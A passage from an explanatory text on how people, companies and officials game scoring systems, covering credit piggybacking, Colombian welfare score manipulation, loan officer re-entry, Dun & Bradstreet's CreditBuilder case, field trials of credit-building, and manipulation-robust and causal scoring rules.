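Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, studied whether companies write their filings to suit the programs that read them. They used automated downloads of a company's filings and the share of the company owned by investors equipped with AI to estimate how many machines read those filings. Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for programs to process and used fewer words that programs count as negative.

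Such companies might simply have had better news to report. To test this, Cao and colleagues used a list of negative words for financial texts that Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published in 2011, which became a standard tool for scoring filings. Their 2020 working paper compares words on that list with words that count as negative only in dictionaries meant for human readers. Good news should reduce both kinds, while an effort to score better with the programs should mainly reduce words on the list, and mainly after its publication, at companies with many machine readers.

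Suppose that words on the list fall from 20 to 16 per thousand at companies with many machine readers, and that the other negative words fall from 20 to 19. Companies with few machine readers see both kinds fall by 1. The estimated response to the list is then

(4 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 3 words per thousand

The figures are invented, but Cao and colleagues found a difference in this direction. They found another after 2018, when BERT, an early language model that takes account of a word's context, became available. The drop in measured negative tone was larger at companies with more to gain from it. Managers at companies with many machine readers also changed how they spoke, and audio software rated their speech as more positive and excited.

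This shows that companies wrote and spoke with the programs in mind, but not that they misled investors. Making tables easier for a program to extract helps every reader, and a company can avoid a word on a list and still disclose the fact behind it. But an investor who trades on the tone score alone could lose money if the score rises while the business stays the same, and Cao and colleagues warn that writing for programs could lead to manipulation and even collusion. To measure the harm, a researcher could match filings from before and after 2011 that have the same tone score, then compare the companies' later profits and defaults. If the later filings were followed by worse results, but only at companies with many machine readers, the score would have become less informative and the investors who relied on it would have been harmed.

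## What happens to scores for people and small businesses

A large company prepares its own accounts, so it can arrange them to suit a rater. People and small businesses have less control over their scores, because banks, credit bureaus and officials enter most of the inputs. To get a better score, they often need someone else to change an input, and that person sometimes has their own reasons for doing so.

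### Renting a stranger's credit history

In the United States, a credit card holder can name other people as authorised users, who may spend on the account but have no legal duty to pay the bill. Lenders report the account to the credit bureaus for both the holder and the authorised users. Its whole history appears on an authorised user's record, even if the account is twenty years old and the user joined it last month.

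Credit scores count authorised-user accounts because of a 1975 rule, Regulation B. Women had complained that they could not get credit because lenders reported joint accounts only in their husbands' names (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010, *Credit Where None is Due?*). The Federal Reserve Board therefore required lenders to report a card account for a spouse who was an authorised user, and to consider it when that spouse applied for credit. But lenders generally report all authorised users without noting which are spouses, so a score that counts these accounts for spouses has to count them for everyone else too. FICO traditionally gave them as much weight as a person's own accounts.

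Parents used the rule to help their children build a credit history. From 2007, companies sold places on strangers' credit card accounts, a practice called piggybacking. A buyer paid $1,000 to $2,000 and received neither the card nor its number, while the account holder could earn about $200 a month. Cutting the interest rate on a $200,000 mortgage by half a percentage point saves about $1,000 in the first year, so a buyer whose score rose enough could soon recover the fee.

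Credit records don't show whether people paid to be added to someone else's account, so Avery and colleagues simulated a purchase. They added the same imaginary account to the June 2003 records of 232,467 people. The account was 16 years old, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. They then rescored everyone with a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to imitate commercial scores. A journal version followed in 2013.

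The average score rose by 6.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100, or roughly 35 points on FICO's scale. Among people whose oldest account was less than two years old, it rose by 22.4 points, or roughly 110 on FICO's. Lenders call their riskiest borrowers subprime and the next group near-prime. The table shows how many people the extra account moved from each of these groups into a better one.

| Borrower's record | Subprime borrowers who moved up | Near-prime borrowers who moved up |
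|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 28% | 35% |
| Two or fewer accounts of their own | 50% | 74% |
| Oldest account under two years old | 43% | 74% |
| More than ten accounts of their own | 19% | 23% |
| Two or more late payments in two years | 8% | 3% |

Avery and colleagues chose the account to give nearly the largest possible gain, so a typical purchase would probably have helped fewer people. Most of the gain went to people lenders knew little about. Some of them may have been good risks with short records, but the extra account was not evidence of that.

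In the Federal Reserve's model, adding an old account with a good payment record lowered the score of about 1 per cent of people. The model has one formula for people with up to two accounts and two for everyone else, depending on whether their record shows serious problems. Someone with two accounts and an old unpaid debt moves to the formula for bad records when they gain a third account, and this move can lower their score by more than the new account raises it. Advice to add such an account would fail for this person, though it would look safe to almost anyone.

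Buying a place on a stranger's account as an authorised user doesn't improve a person's ability to pay. Authorised-user accounts do help to predict repayment when people acquire them in the ordinary way, as 35 per cent of the people in the data had. A person on a relative's account may manage the household's money, or be able to turn to that relative in a bad month, unlike someone who has rented a place from a stranger. Avery and colleagues refitted the model without these accounts and measured how well it separated good borrowers from bad ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap, at any score, between the share of bad borrowers and the share of good borrowers below that score. It fell only from 57.1 to 57.0 points overall, but from 42.7 to 40.2 among people with two or fewer accounts of their own.

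The data predate the paid trade in authorised-user places, so they cannot show whether it made scores less accurate. In 2007 Fitch Ratings, another rating agency, pointed to authorised-user accounts on the records of high-scoring borrowers who had defaulted on mortgages. Such accounts are so common that this means little unless we know how often they appear among similar borrowers who kept paying. A better test would compare later defaults among customers of a company that sells these places with those among other people who had the same scores.

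Some score makers left the accounts out. Equifax, one of the credit bureaus, said in a statement carried by insideARM that neither its own Risk Score 3.0 nor VantageScore, a rival to FICO's score, used them. FICO also announced a change in 2007, and University of Illinois' *A Change in the FICO Scoring System Seals the Gap* (2007) warned that it would greatly affect wives, since 61 per cent of self-described authorised users in one survey were women. The simulation suggests that wives would lose little on average. When Avery and colleagues refitted their model without the accounts, the scores of married women who were authorised users fell by 0.28 points and those of married men by 0.04. Authorised users with two or fewer accounts of their own lost the most, at 5.2 points, or about 26 on FICO's scale.

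In the end FICO kept authorised-user accounts in its scores but gave them less weight, and tried to separate genuine authorised users from strangers who had paid to be added. FICO said there were more than 50 million genuine authorised users, according to the personal finance blog Consumerism Commentary. It does not disclose how it tells the two groups apart.

People still buy places as authorised users on other people's accounts. Microblink's *Credit Piggybacking*, a guide from a company that sells identity-checking software, reports that many scoring models now discount authorised-user accounts, particularly when the two people have different addresses and surnames. It describes buying a place as a legal grey area, and possibly bank fraud if the buyer uses it to get credit that a lender would otherwise refuse. The figures of 28 and 35 per cent assume a model that counts the accounts in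 full, so the gain should be smaller under a model that discounts them. The discount may also affect honest users, such as a student on the account of a grandmother who has a different surname and lives in another city.

### Welfare scores that officials changed

Someone who buys a place on an account chooses to change the input, but in Colombia the people who changed the inputs were often local officials, and the families may not have known.

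From 1994 the Colombian government used a poverty score to decide who could get subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. Each family got a score from 0, the poorest, to 100, based on interview answers about its home, utilities, education, income and members. In towns and cities, families that scored 47 or less qualified. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

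*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010; journal version 2011) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas, collected between 1994 and 2003. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the number of people at each score dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew over the following years. Before 1998, any such drop was indistinguishable from chance.

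A recession in 1999, which made many Colombians poorer, would not have pushed them to one side of a particular score. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a benefit to gain, and the scores showed no drop at 47. They then calculated the score for every possible set of answers, about 16 billion, and found no jump there either, so the formula itself does not produce more scores just below the line.

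The recorded score usually matched the recorded answers, so most of the cheating must have happened in the answers. About 415,000 people lived in families whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of other families interviewed in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97 per cent had scores below 47, compared with about half of people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with some 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but their records all showed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and a score of 31.

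Families cheated too, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding their belongings or borrowing children for the interview. But the pattern around elections suggests that politicians were involved. In the six months before a vote for mayor, the drop at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous election had been close. A previous race one standard deviation closer went with a drop 0.18 standard deviations larger. At other times, the closeness of the race made no difference. The closeness of the last race hardly affects a family's reasons for lying, but a politician who expects another close race has more to gain from handing out insurance.

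The timing makes this unusually good evidence about what happens when the people who enter the data learn the formula. It isn't perfect, because the public's understanding of how to qualify was changing in the same years. Many people had at first thought that an interview was enough, and in that period interviews had become more frequent around elections. As the public learned that only a low score counted, low scores became more useful for politicians to offer.

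Camacho and Conover estimate that roughly three million people had their scores changed, about a third of the number who should have qualified according to the surveys. The cost came to around 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. This did harm if those people got insurance through political connections, because the money could have helped poorer families. But if they were in real need and the formula had missed them, the false answers corrected its mistake.

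For a second round of interviews, which began in 2003, the government wrote a new questionnaire and kept the new formula secret. According to Camacho and Conover, other researchers have since documented manipulation by individuals in that round as well. Even without knowing the formula, a family can guess that it will look poorer without a washing machine.

### Loan officers who try again

Some banks have tried to keep human judgement out of scoring by using only hard information, meaning facts such as income and existing debts. Someone still has to type in the facts, and at many banks that person earns more when more loans go through.

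In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied almost 250,000 retail loan applications and found that loan officers whose pay depended on loan volume significantly manipulated the ratings. An officer could enter an applicant's details, see the rating, change a figure and try again. An officer who did this was in effect searching by hand for a counterfactual explanation and then entering it as if it were true.

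Officers also have honest reasons to enter details twice, such as a typing error or a missing payslip. The 2013 working paper by Berg, Puri and Rocholl accounts for this by comparing applicants whose first scores fall just below and just above the approval cut-off. The two groups are almost equally risky, and typing errors should be equally common in both. But officers re-entered details to move loans over the cut-off, and they did the same when the cut-off changed.

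Loans with more entries were also more likely to default, which suggests that the extra entries did more than correct mistakes. The studies of authorised-user accounts lack this evidence on outcomes. Here too, the most informative comparison is between loans that ended with the same score.

Repeated entry can inflate a score even if the officer never types a figure they know to be false. Suppose an applicant has irregular earnings, and a reasonable guess at their income typically puts the score 10 points too high or too low but is right on average. If the officer makes three independent guesses and keeps the highest score, it will be about 8.5 points too high on average.

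*Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes an experiment in which a bank switched loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. They made 31 per cent more loans, the loans were 15 per cent larger, and the default rate was 28 per cent higher. An increase of that size would raise a default rate of 5 per cent to 6.4 per cent. The officers also had some say over approvals, so the increase includes the effect of laxer judgement as well as any altered data.

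The bank loses money on the extra defaults, and some borrowers end up with loans they can't afford, perhaps without knowing that the officer changed their details. Honest applicants may later get worse scores than they should, because a model retrained on inflated incomes will overestimate the risk at a given income.

### Careful driving during the trial period

In these cases only the record changed, but sometimes the person's behavior changes too. Some car insurers monitor how a customer drives for a limited period, then use the results to set the price. A driver who wants a lower price can brake more gently and keep to the speed limit, which makes them less likely to crash while they do so.

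*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) cites research by Lee and others showing that people drive differently while an insurer temporarily monitors them, which makes the insurer's predictions worse. Driving more carefully lowers their risk during the monitoring, but if they return to old habits afterward, they keep paying the lower price even though their risk has risen again.

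Suppose a driver has a 1.0 per cent chance of a claim in an ordinary month and a 0.7 per cent chance in a month under observation. After a three-month trial, the insurer sets a price for the next year that assumes 0.7 per cent a month, or 8.4 claims a year for every 100 such drivers. If they all go back to their old habits, there will be 12 claims, 3.6 more than the price assumed. The trial prevented about one claim per 100 drivers, a real benefit but much smaller than the 3.6 extra claims.

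If every driver's risk fell by the same proportion during the trial, an insurer could correct for this by raising everyone's predicted claims by the same percentage. Differences between drivers are harder to correct for. One driver may have a 0.7 per cent chance of a claim in every month of the year, while another may reach 0.7 only during the trial. The insurer can't tell them apart and has to charge them the same, so the driver who is always careful pays part of the other's premium. Monitoring for the whole year would distinguish them and give both a reason to stay careful, but they would give up more privacy.

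### Paying for a better business credit report

Dun & Bradstreet, one of the largest suppliers of credit scores for small businesses, has also sold products to help businesses improve their scores. It collects information on hundreds of millions of businesses and other organisations, and sells reports and scores to suppliers and lenders who want to know whether a customer will pay. Its CreditBuilder products let a business submit the names of its own suppliers as "trade references". Dun & Bradstreet would contact these suppliers, confirm that the business had paid its bills, and add the payments to the business's report.

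Many businesses had a reason to want CreditBuilder. Only about 3,000 to 5,000 companies send payment records to Dun & Bradstreet automatically, according to *In the Matter of Dun & Bradstreet, Inc*, a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. A business that always pays on time can therefore have an almost empty report. The three main versions of CreditBuilder cost 899, 1,499 and 1,999 dollars a year. One salesperson called adding references "a really easy process".

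The FTC alleged that Dun & Bradstreet rejected more than half of the references its customers submitted, and that thousands of paying customers who tried to use the product had none accepted. The company rejected references from any supplier that already sent it records automatically, even if that supplier had sent nothing about the customer. It also kept a list of companies it would not contact, including well-known computer, telecommunications and delivery firms. It rejected small suppliers whose own files were incomplete, sometimes because a telephone number was missing. It did not tell customers why it had rejected a reference, so some of them submitted the same one repeatedly.

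Dun & Bradstreet settled without admitting the allegations. An order that became final in April 2022 required it to offer refunds to many past customers. According to the FTC, the company also had to tell prospective customers how often it accepted references.

Justice Department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), which followed a referral by the FTC, alleged that the company had broken this order. It also gave the acceptance rates, which had fallen:

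| Year | References accepted |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28% |
| 2022 | 20% |
| 2023 | 19% |

These rates make the product's value easier to judge. A business needs at least three payment records to get a PAYDEX score, Dun & Bradstreet's measure of how promptly it pays. Take a new business with no records that submits four references, each with a 19 per cent chance of acceptance. If the chances are independent, the probability that all four fail is

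0.81⁴ ≈ 43 per cent

and the probability that at least three succeed is only about 2 per cent. With 12 references, it rises to about 41 per cent. In reality the chances are not independent, since a business whose suppliers are all very small may find that the company rejects every one of them.

Accepted references didn't always count toward the score either. Between March and September 2022, a fault in Dun & Bradstreet's computer systems stopped a growing share of its payment data from updating, and 7,795 updates based on customers' references failed. The company did not notice for almost six months. In its own checks of sales calls from May 2022 to February 2024, it found that salespeople made serious errors when telling customers about references in 14 per cent of the cases reviewed. According to the complaint, salespeople on some calls suggested that a business had to buy a product to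 build credit at all.

In January 2026, a federal court entered a settlement in a case against Dun & Bradstreet. The Justice Department's *Dun & Bradstreet to Pay $5.7M to Resolve Alleged Violations* lists a $2.06 million penalty and $2.79 million in refunds, on top of $0.92 million the company had already refunded. Part of the case concerned overcharging for renewals. In Dun & Bradstreet's *Our Commitment to FTC Compliance* (2026), the company blames "some inconsistencies related to our legacy systems" and says it found the problems itself and reported them promptly. Both cases ended in settlements, so no court has tested the allegations at trial.

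If the figures are right, most of this advice failed because the new input never entered the model, even though customers did what the seller told them to do. In the simulations, by contrast, advice fails because the model has changed or too many people have followed it. The seller was also the scorer, so it could check a supplier against its own exclusion list before taking the money. It had little reason to, since a gap in a business's report made the product attractive. The FTC alleged that the company trained its salespeople to offer a more expensive version to customers who complained about rejected references.

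In a lawsuit reported by Courthouse News, a firm called O&R claimed that Dun & Bradstreet lowered its rating after it bought CreditBuilder, because Dun & Bradstreet had rejected its references. This is one side's account of a single case, and the two government complaints don't show how much scores rose for customers whose references Dun & Bradstreet accepted. Unlike the randomised trials of credit-building products for individuals, the complaints also have no comparison group of similar businesses that didn't buy the product.

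An accepted reference doesn't change how likely the business is to pay, which would make it gaming, but it adds real payments that were missing from the report. If the business pays everyone on time, the higher score is more accurate than the old one. But businesses choose which suppliers to name. A business that pays six of its ten suppliers on time and the other four late can submit only the six, and a new supplier who reads the report will see a customer that always pays on time.

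## What experiments with scored people show

People who pay for help with their credit, look up their score, or try to work out a lender's formula may already be getting their finances in order, so their scores might have risen anyway. A trial can separate the effect of help from the traits of people who seek it by assigning the help at random.

### Loans that build a credit record

A credit-builder loan works more like a savings plan than a loan. St. Louis Community Credit Union puts $600 into a locked account in the customer's name. The customer pays about $54 a month for a year, and the credit union releases $50 after each payment. In total, the customer pays $648 and receives $600, and the credit union takes almost no risk. Credit bureaus record the payments like those on any other instalment loan, so a year of paying on time should help a score, but a payment 30 days late stays on the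 record for seven years.

Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022), in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, tested this loan on 1,531 of the credit union's members who had expressed interest in it. Nearly a fifth had no credit score, and the others had an average score of about 560, compared with about 700 nationally. The researchers offered everyone the loan, but randomly chose who could sign up on the spot and who first had to take a free online course in personal finance, lasting about 50 minutes. Staff didn't enforce the requirement and only six people started the course, but the requirement still put many people off. Within 18 months, 30 per cent of those who could sign up at once had opened a loan, compared with 12 per cent of those told to take the course.

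Easier access to the loan lowered scores by an estimated average of 1.9 points over the three checks that followed, but the standard error was 2.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Easier access also had no clear effect on whether people had a score at all.

Burke and colleagues describe the effect on scores as a fairly precise zero. That is true of easier access, but less so of the loan itself, because easier access led only 18 more people in every 100 to open one. If it affected only those people, then roughly

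effect of opening a loan = effect of easier access / 0.18

This gives a fall of about 11 points, with a 95 per cent range from a fall of 40 to a gain of 19. A large average gain is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not rule out a modest gain or a considerable loss.

Simply comparing customers would have made the loan look much more effective. Among people who could sign up at once, scores rose by 11 points more for those who opened a loan than for those who didn't. Burke and colleagues conclude that those who opened a loan were improving anyway. The range above is too wide to rule out some help from the loan, but a seller who advertised the 11 points would be crediting the loan with customers' own progress.

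### Who gained and who lost

The average effect was about zero, but some people gained and others lost. Burke and colleagues used a machine-learning method that searches for groups with different effects and checks them on people left out of the search. The clearest difference was between people who used instalment credit a lot at the start and people who used it little. The measure of use combines how many instalment loans a person had, whether they had any, and how often they had recently applied for credit.

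| Use of instalment credit at the start | Effect on score after 6 months | Effect after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | +15 | +13 |
| Highest third | −17 | −15 |

The standard errors are 6 or 7 points. In a 2019 draft, Burke and colleagues describe the split more simply, saying that people who already had loans fared worse and people without loans fared better. By 18 months, there was no longer evidence that the effect differed from person to person.

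These figures are also effects of easier access. Take-up did not differ significantly between the thirds, so dividing by 0.18 would imply that people who opened a loan because it was easy gained about 80 points or lost about 90, depending on their third. Those changes seem too large for payments of $54 a month. The real difference between the thirds is probably smaller, although its direction held up after the researchers corrected for testing many possible differences.

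The losses came from late payments. In the highest third, easier access to the loan raised late payments by 0.22 standard deviations, probably mostly on debts that people already had. Late payments didn't rise in the other two thirds. The credit union returned most of each payment immediately, but 64 per cent of the sample had less than $54 in their accounts there when the trial began. Burke and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident about making future payments, or may have paid too little attention to how short of cash they would be.

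For these borrowers, the product both lowered the score and worsened the outcome. Some of the harm fell on their other lenders, who had no part in the sale. The credit union did not check applicants' credit reports, but existing loans are easy to find in those reports, so a provider could warn or turn away applicants who have them.

People who chose to open a credit-builder loan tended to have rising scores, so the decision itself was informative. But lenders could not easily use this information, because the bureaus put credit-builder loans in the same category as other instalment loans. Burke and colleagues recommend a separate category.

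In a working-paper version, Burke and colleagues also report suggestive evidence that the loan made scores worse at predicting default in some cases. The abstract of the journal version does not include this finding. The finding is plausible because a customer who gets $50 back after each $54 payment can use it towards the next one. After the first month, they need only about $4 of new money per payment, but their credit record looks like that of someone who can afford $54.

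### Telling people they can see their score

A much larger trial gave people information without selling them anything. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021), Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman studied more than 400,000 people with student loans from Sallie Mae. The treatment group received a quarterly email about logging on to the lender's website to view their FICO score, according to *Borrowers Aware of FICO Scores Are Less Likely to Be Over-due* (2019), a summary from NBER, an American economic research organisation. The emails significantly reduced late payments and raised scores.

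This is good evidence of improvement, because paying on time is the largest part of a FICO score and very close to what the score is meant to predict. A borrower who wants a better score and knows only that late payments hurt it will try to pay on time, which is what lenders want. The emails also created no new debt, unlike the loan in St. Louis.

In a trial this large, however, a statistically significant effect can be very small. With two groups of 200,000 and a late-payment rate of 10 per cent, for example, a difference of 0.2 percentage points would be significant. An effect that small could still be worthwhile, since an email costs almost nothing, but it would not change most borrowers' chances of getting a loan.

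Some of the effect may have come from being reminded of the loan rather than from the score. The cause matters little to the borrower as long as the payment arrives, but a future lender cares whether the habit lasts. If people paid on time only while the emails kept coming, their scores would be too high once the emails stopped, as with drivers who are careful only during an insurer's trial period.

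### Paying people to look like high earners

Unlike these two trials, the experiment in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) gave people a formula. It involved 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that score them on how they use their phones, and about 27 per cent of adults had such a loan at the time. Some people game these scores. One fraudster spent months testing a lender's rule with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

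Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use in a similar way and paid people according to what a rule inferred about them. For instance, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) in a week if the rule predicted that they had a high income. Sending fewer texts doesn't raise anyone's income, so any change made for the reward was gaming. Participants had reported their incomes in a survey, so the researchers could measure the rule's errors without waiting years for defaults.

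#### Measuring how hard each input is to change

Before testing any full rule, the researchers measured how readily people changed each input. Each week, they randomly assigned each participant either a flat payment or a reward for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every call received. The amounts varied at random, and some were deductions. Participants had to opt in each week before they saw the task, so an unattractive task could not affect who opted in.

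The researchers assumed that small changes are easy and larger ones get steadily harder. If changing an input by d units costs a person ½cd², and the reward is b per unit, the person gains

bd − ½cd²

This is largest when d = b/c. The response to a known reward therefore reveals c. If a reward of 1 cent per text leads someone to send 25 more texts, c is 1/25, or 0.04. These are some of the estimates:

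| Input | Estimated c | Extra units per cent of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts cost little to send, and it is easy to get a friend to reply. Calls cost more, and incoming calls depend on other people. The estimates for single inputs can be imprecise. In a simpler analysis, a reward of 1 cent per text produced 24.5 more texts, with a standard error of 16. Rewarding one input sometimes changed another. For example, people paid for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to call.

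People also differed in gaming ability. Someone at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. Most of the harm that gaming does to a rule comes from these differences. If everyone sends 30 extra texts, the rule's designer can subtract 30 from each count. But when two people who normally send 20 texts raise that to 40 and 60, the rule treats them differently even though they are otherwise the same.

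#### A rule that allows for gaming

An ordinary rule chooses a constant a and a weight b for each input to fit people's usual behaviour. With one input, it minimises the average of

(y − a − bx)²

where y is the payment a person should get, given their true income or other trait, and x is their usual behaviour. The researchers' alternative instead minimises the average of

(y − a − b(x + b/c))²

The term b/c is the change that the weight itself causes. A heavier weight makes more use of the information in an input, but it also encourages more gaming. The calculation uses the spread of c across people because each person's skill at gaming is unknown.

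For income, the two rules paid these amounts, in cents per call or text, on top of a fixed sum of about $3:

| Input | Ordinary rule | Rule that allows for gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Texts sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Texts received | +0.07 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0 | −0.12 |

The second rule gave less weight to texts, which are easy to change, and kept most of the weight on calls. Both rules used only three inputs so that participants could read the rules on a small screen.

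#### What happened when people saw the rule

The final stage randomized which trait the app would guess, which rule it would use, and whether the participant saw the rule. Those who saw it got the formula in words and a calculator with sliders. The table gives the root mean squared error across all traits, a measure of how far payments were from what people should have received.

| | Participants did not see the rule | Participants saw the rule |
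|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Rule that allows for gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23 per cent. Switching to the other rule at the same time limited the rise to 9.3 per cent. Across all the traits, the difference between the two disclosed rules was statistically significant, but for income alone it was only $0.19 and could easily have been due to chance.

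The experiment also suggests that people often fail to raise a score without advice. Participants' average responses went in the rewarded direction only 38.5 per cent of the time when they did not see the rule, compared with 75.4 per cent when they did. In the income task, people who had to guess made about five fewer calls and sent 12 or 13 more texts, although the ordinary rule rewarded the opposite. Those who saw the rule made about 14 more calls and sent 17 or 18 fewer texts.

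Under the ordinary rule, those average changes, together with changes in texts received, would have earned people who saw the formula about 15 cents and cost people who guessed about 7 cents. Weekly payments in this task averaged more than $3, so knowing the formula was worth little, and the estimates are so imprecise that the true gain could be zero. The gain may have been larger for other traits. Across all of them, people who saw the ordinary rule earned an average of $3.96, compared with $3.54 for those who saw the rule that accounts for gaming.

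#### How far the result carries over to lending

The choice of traits probably made the second rule look better than it would for a typical trait. Björkegren and colleagues explain in a 2026 appendix that they favoured traits for which the two rules differed enough, a criterion not in their original plan. They acknowledge that such traits may be unusually sensitive to gaming. Even the better rule predicted income poorly, because phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in income between people.

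Real borrowers have longer than a week to discover and share tricks, and the researchers tried to allow for this. In an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren and colleagues describe using focus groups to find the best ways of changing each behaviour, then discussing such methods with every participant at the start.

A more basic difference is that their model, like that of Hardt and colleagues, treats every change as gaming. A lender that applied the method to debt might give debt less weight because some borrowers can easily pay it down, even though paying it down makes them safer borrowers.

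Few lenders could run months of paid experiments to measure c. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured values. Even so, in simulations of a disclosed income rule, using the guesses reduced the error from $3.88 to $3.64, close to the $3.59 achieved with measured values. For a rule that predicted intelligence, the guesses made almost no difference.

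### Whether people respond as theory assumes

Most theories of gaming assume that people know the rule and find their best response to it. In Kenya, people's responses grew roughly in proportion to the reward, as the researchers' model predicted. The model also predicted an error of $4.02 for the disclosed rule that accounts for gaming, close to the actual $4.13. But it predicted $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rule, when the actual error was $4.64, so a lender relying on the model would have greatly overestimated the harm from disclosing that rule.

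Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Rational Illusion* that such errors are to be expected, because people do not weigh gains and costs as the theory assumes. They cite two 2025 studies, by Ebrahimi and others and by Xie and others, as evidence that real manipulation departs substantially from rational behaviour. Their model draws on prospect theory, which holds that people making risky choices feel losses more strongly than equal gains, judge results against a personal reference point, and give too much weight to small probabilities.

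Lv and colleagues show that a scorer who misjudges how people will respond can refuse qualified people or accept unqualified ones. In the earlier example of 400 applicants, a lender raises its bar from 600 to 700 because it expects people to raise their scores by up to 100 points. If everyone is too discouraged to try, the lender refuses 100 qualified people. If fear of refusal makes people spend one and a half times what the loan is worth, the lender accepts 50 unqualified people who started between 550 and 600. A lender therefore needs to know how its own applicants behave to set the bar well.

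Lv and colleagues tested their method on artificial and real data sets. These tests can show that the method works if people behave as prospect theory describes, but not that scored people do behave that way. The Kenyan results give a little evidence on this. If people feel losses more strongly than gains, a deduction for each text should change behaviour more than an equal reward. Participants seemed to respond less to deductions, but the comparison is not a fair test of the theory because nobody can send fewer than zero texts and it is hard to stop other people from calling.

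### Asking people what advice they could follow

User studies of algorithmic recourse often measure what people think of the advice. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological and interview studies which suggest that letting people rank their preferences takes little effort and improves their satisfaction and trust. Satisfaction and trust don't show whether people carry out the advice, or whether it works when they do.

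Budde and colleagues propose asking people, before calculating any advice, which inputs they cannot change and how hard they would find it to change the others. One applicant may be able to ask for a smaller loan but not earn more, while another may be able to do the reverse. The researchers then used artificial and real data sets to test the effect of such answers.

Ruling out inputs often made the advice worse. The remaining changes were less likely to get the person accepted and more likely to produce an unrealistic combination of inputs. Rankings worsened the advice less, but the method still recommended some of the changes people liked least. The answers also showed differences between social groups in how difficult and realistic the advice was. A method that assumes everyone can change the same things would miss these differences.

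Budde and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, since a false answer would only get them advice they cannot use. But people can answer truthfully and still misjudge what they can manage, as many evidently did in the St. Louis trial. Everyone in the trial had expressed interest in the credit-builder loan, which required one payment of $54 a month, yet about 40 per cent of those who opened one made at least one payment more than 30 days late.

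Personal preferences can also steer advice towards gaming. If an applicant truthfully says that the only easy change is to ask for a higher card limit, a method that uses that answer will recommend the request whenever it would get the applicant accepted. The applicant may be very satisfied with this advice but no more likely to repay.

None of the three field trials tested advice calculated for each person from a scoring model. The St. Louis trial comes closest because it followed people's scores for at least 18 months, but it offered everyone the same product. A trial of recourse could use the lottery suggested earlier for companies, but with applicants whom a lender has refused.

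The trial would need many people, because some would ignore the advice and others would make the same changes without it. If the advice led only 18 more people in every 100 to act, as easier access did in St. Louis, the trial would need about 31 times as many participants as it would if everyone given the advice followed it and nobody else made the changes. Lenders can reach that many people cheaply by email, as the student-loan trial did with 400,000 borrowers.

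## Remedies for gaming and how they have been tested

The Kenyan scoring rule limited the damage from gaming by giving less weight to inputs that people could easily change. A scorer can also drop such inputs, encourage changes that help people repay, hide the rule, or check what people report. Each remedy has drawbacks, and honest applicants usually bear some of them.

### Scoring on causes and on effects that people cannot change

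Kühne and colleagues give the example of an insurer that prices policies using a car's safety features and colour. Both predict claims, but only the safety features help prevent them. If the insurer ignores colour, a driver who wants a lower price has to make the car safer.

A rule based only on causal inputs therefore rewards improvement, as long as people report those inputs truthfully. It also keeps its accuracy better. If spare income helps people repay, a given amount of it implies the same chance of repayment however many people raise theirs. However, leaving out effect inputs loses information, because they often predict well.

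The "stable blanket" recovers some of that information. It consists of the causes of the outcome, the direct effects that people cannot manipulate, and the other causes of those effects. It leaves out every effect that people can manipulate, and anything which that effect influences in turn. Here is an example from credit:

```
spare income ---> ability to repay ---> late bills <--- number of bills
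                         |
                         v
                  card utilisation ---> another lender's score
```

Suppose suppliers report late bills directly, and borrowers cannot change this record except by becoming better able to pay. The total number of bills helps the lender interpret the record, since three late bills out of five are worse than three out of fifty. The stable blanket then consists of spare income, late bills and the total number of bills. It excludes card utilisation, which a borrower can lower by getting a higher limit, and the other lender's score, which depends on utilisation.

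A calculation shows the trade-off. Take the earlier model of a borrower's ability to repay, Y, and give it two effect inputs:

Y = X_C + U_Y

X_S = Y + U_S

X_M = Y + U_M

X_C is spare income, X_S is an effect that people cannot change, and X_M is one that they can. X_C and the three U terms are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each input measures Y equally well, so the lender's best estimate is the average of the inputs it uses. Suppose everyone raises X_M by 3 without changing Y.

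| Inputs used | Average squared error before | Average squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| X_C only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X_C and X_S (stable blanket) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.33 | 1.33 |

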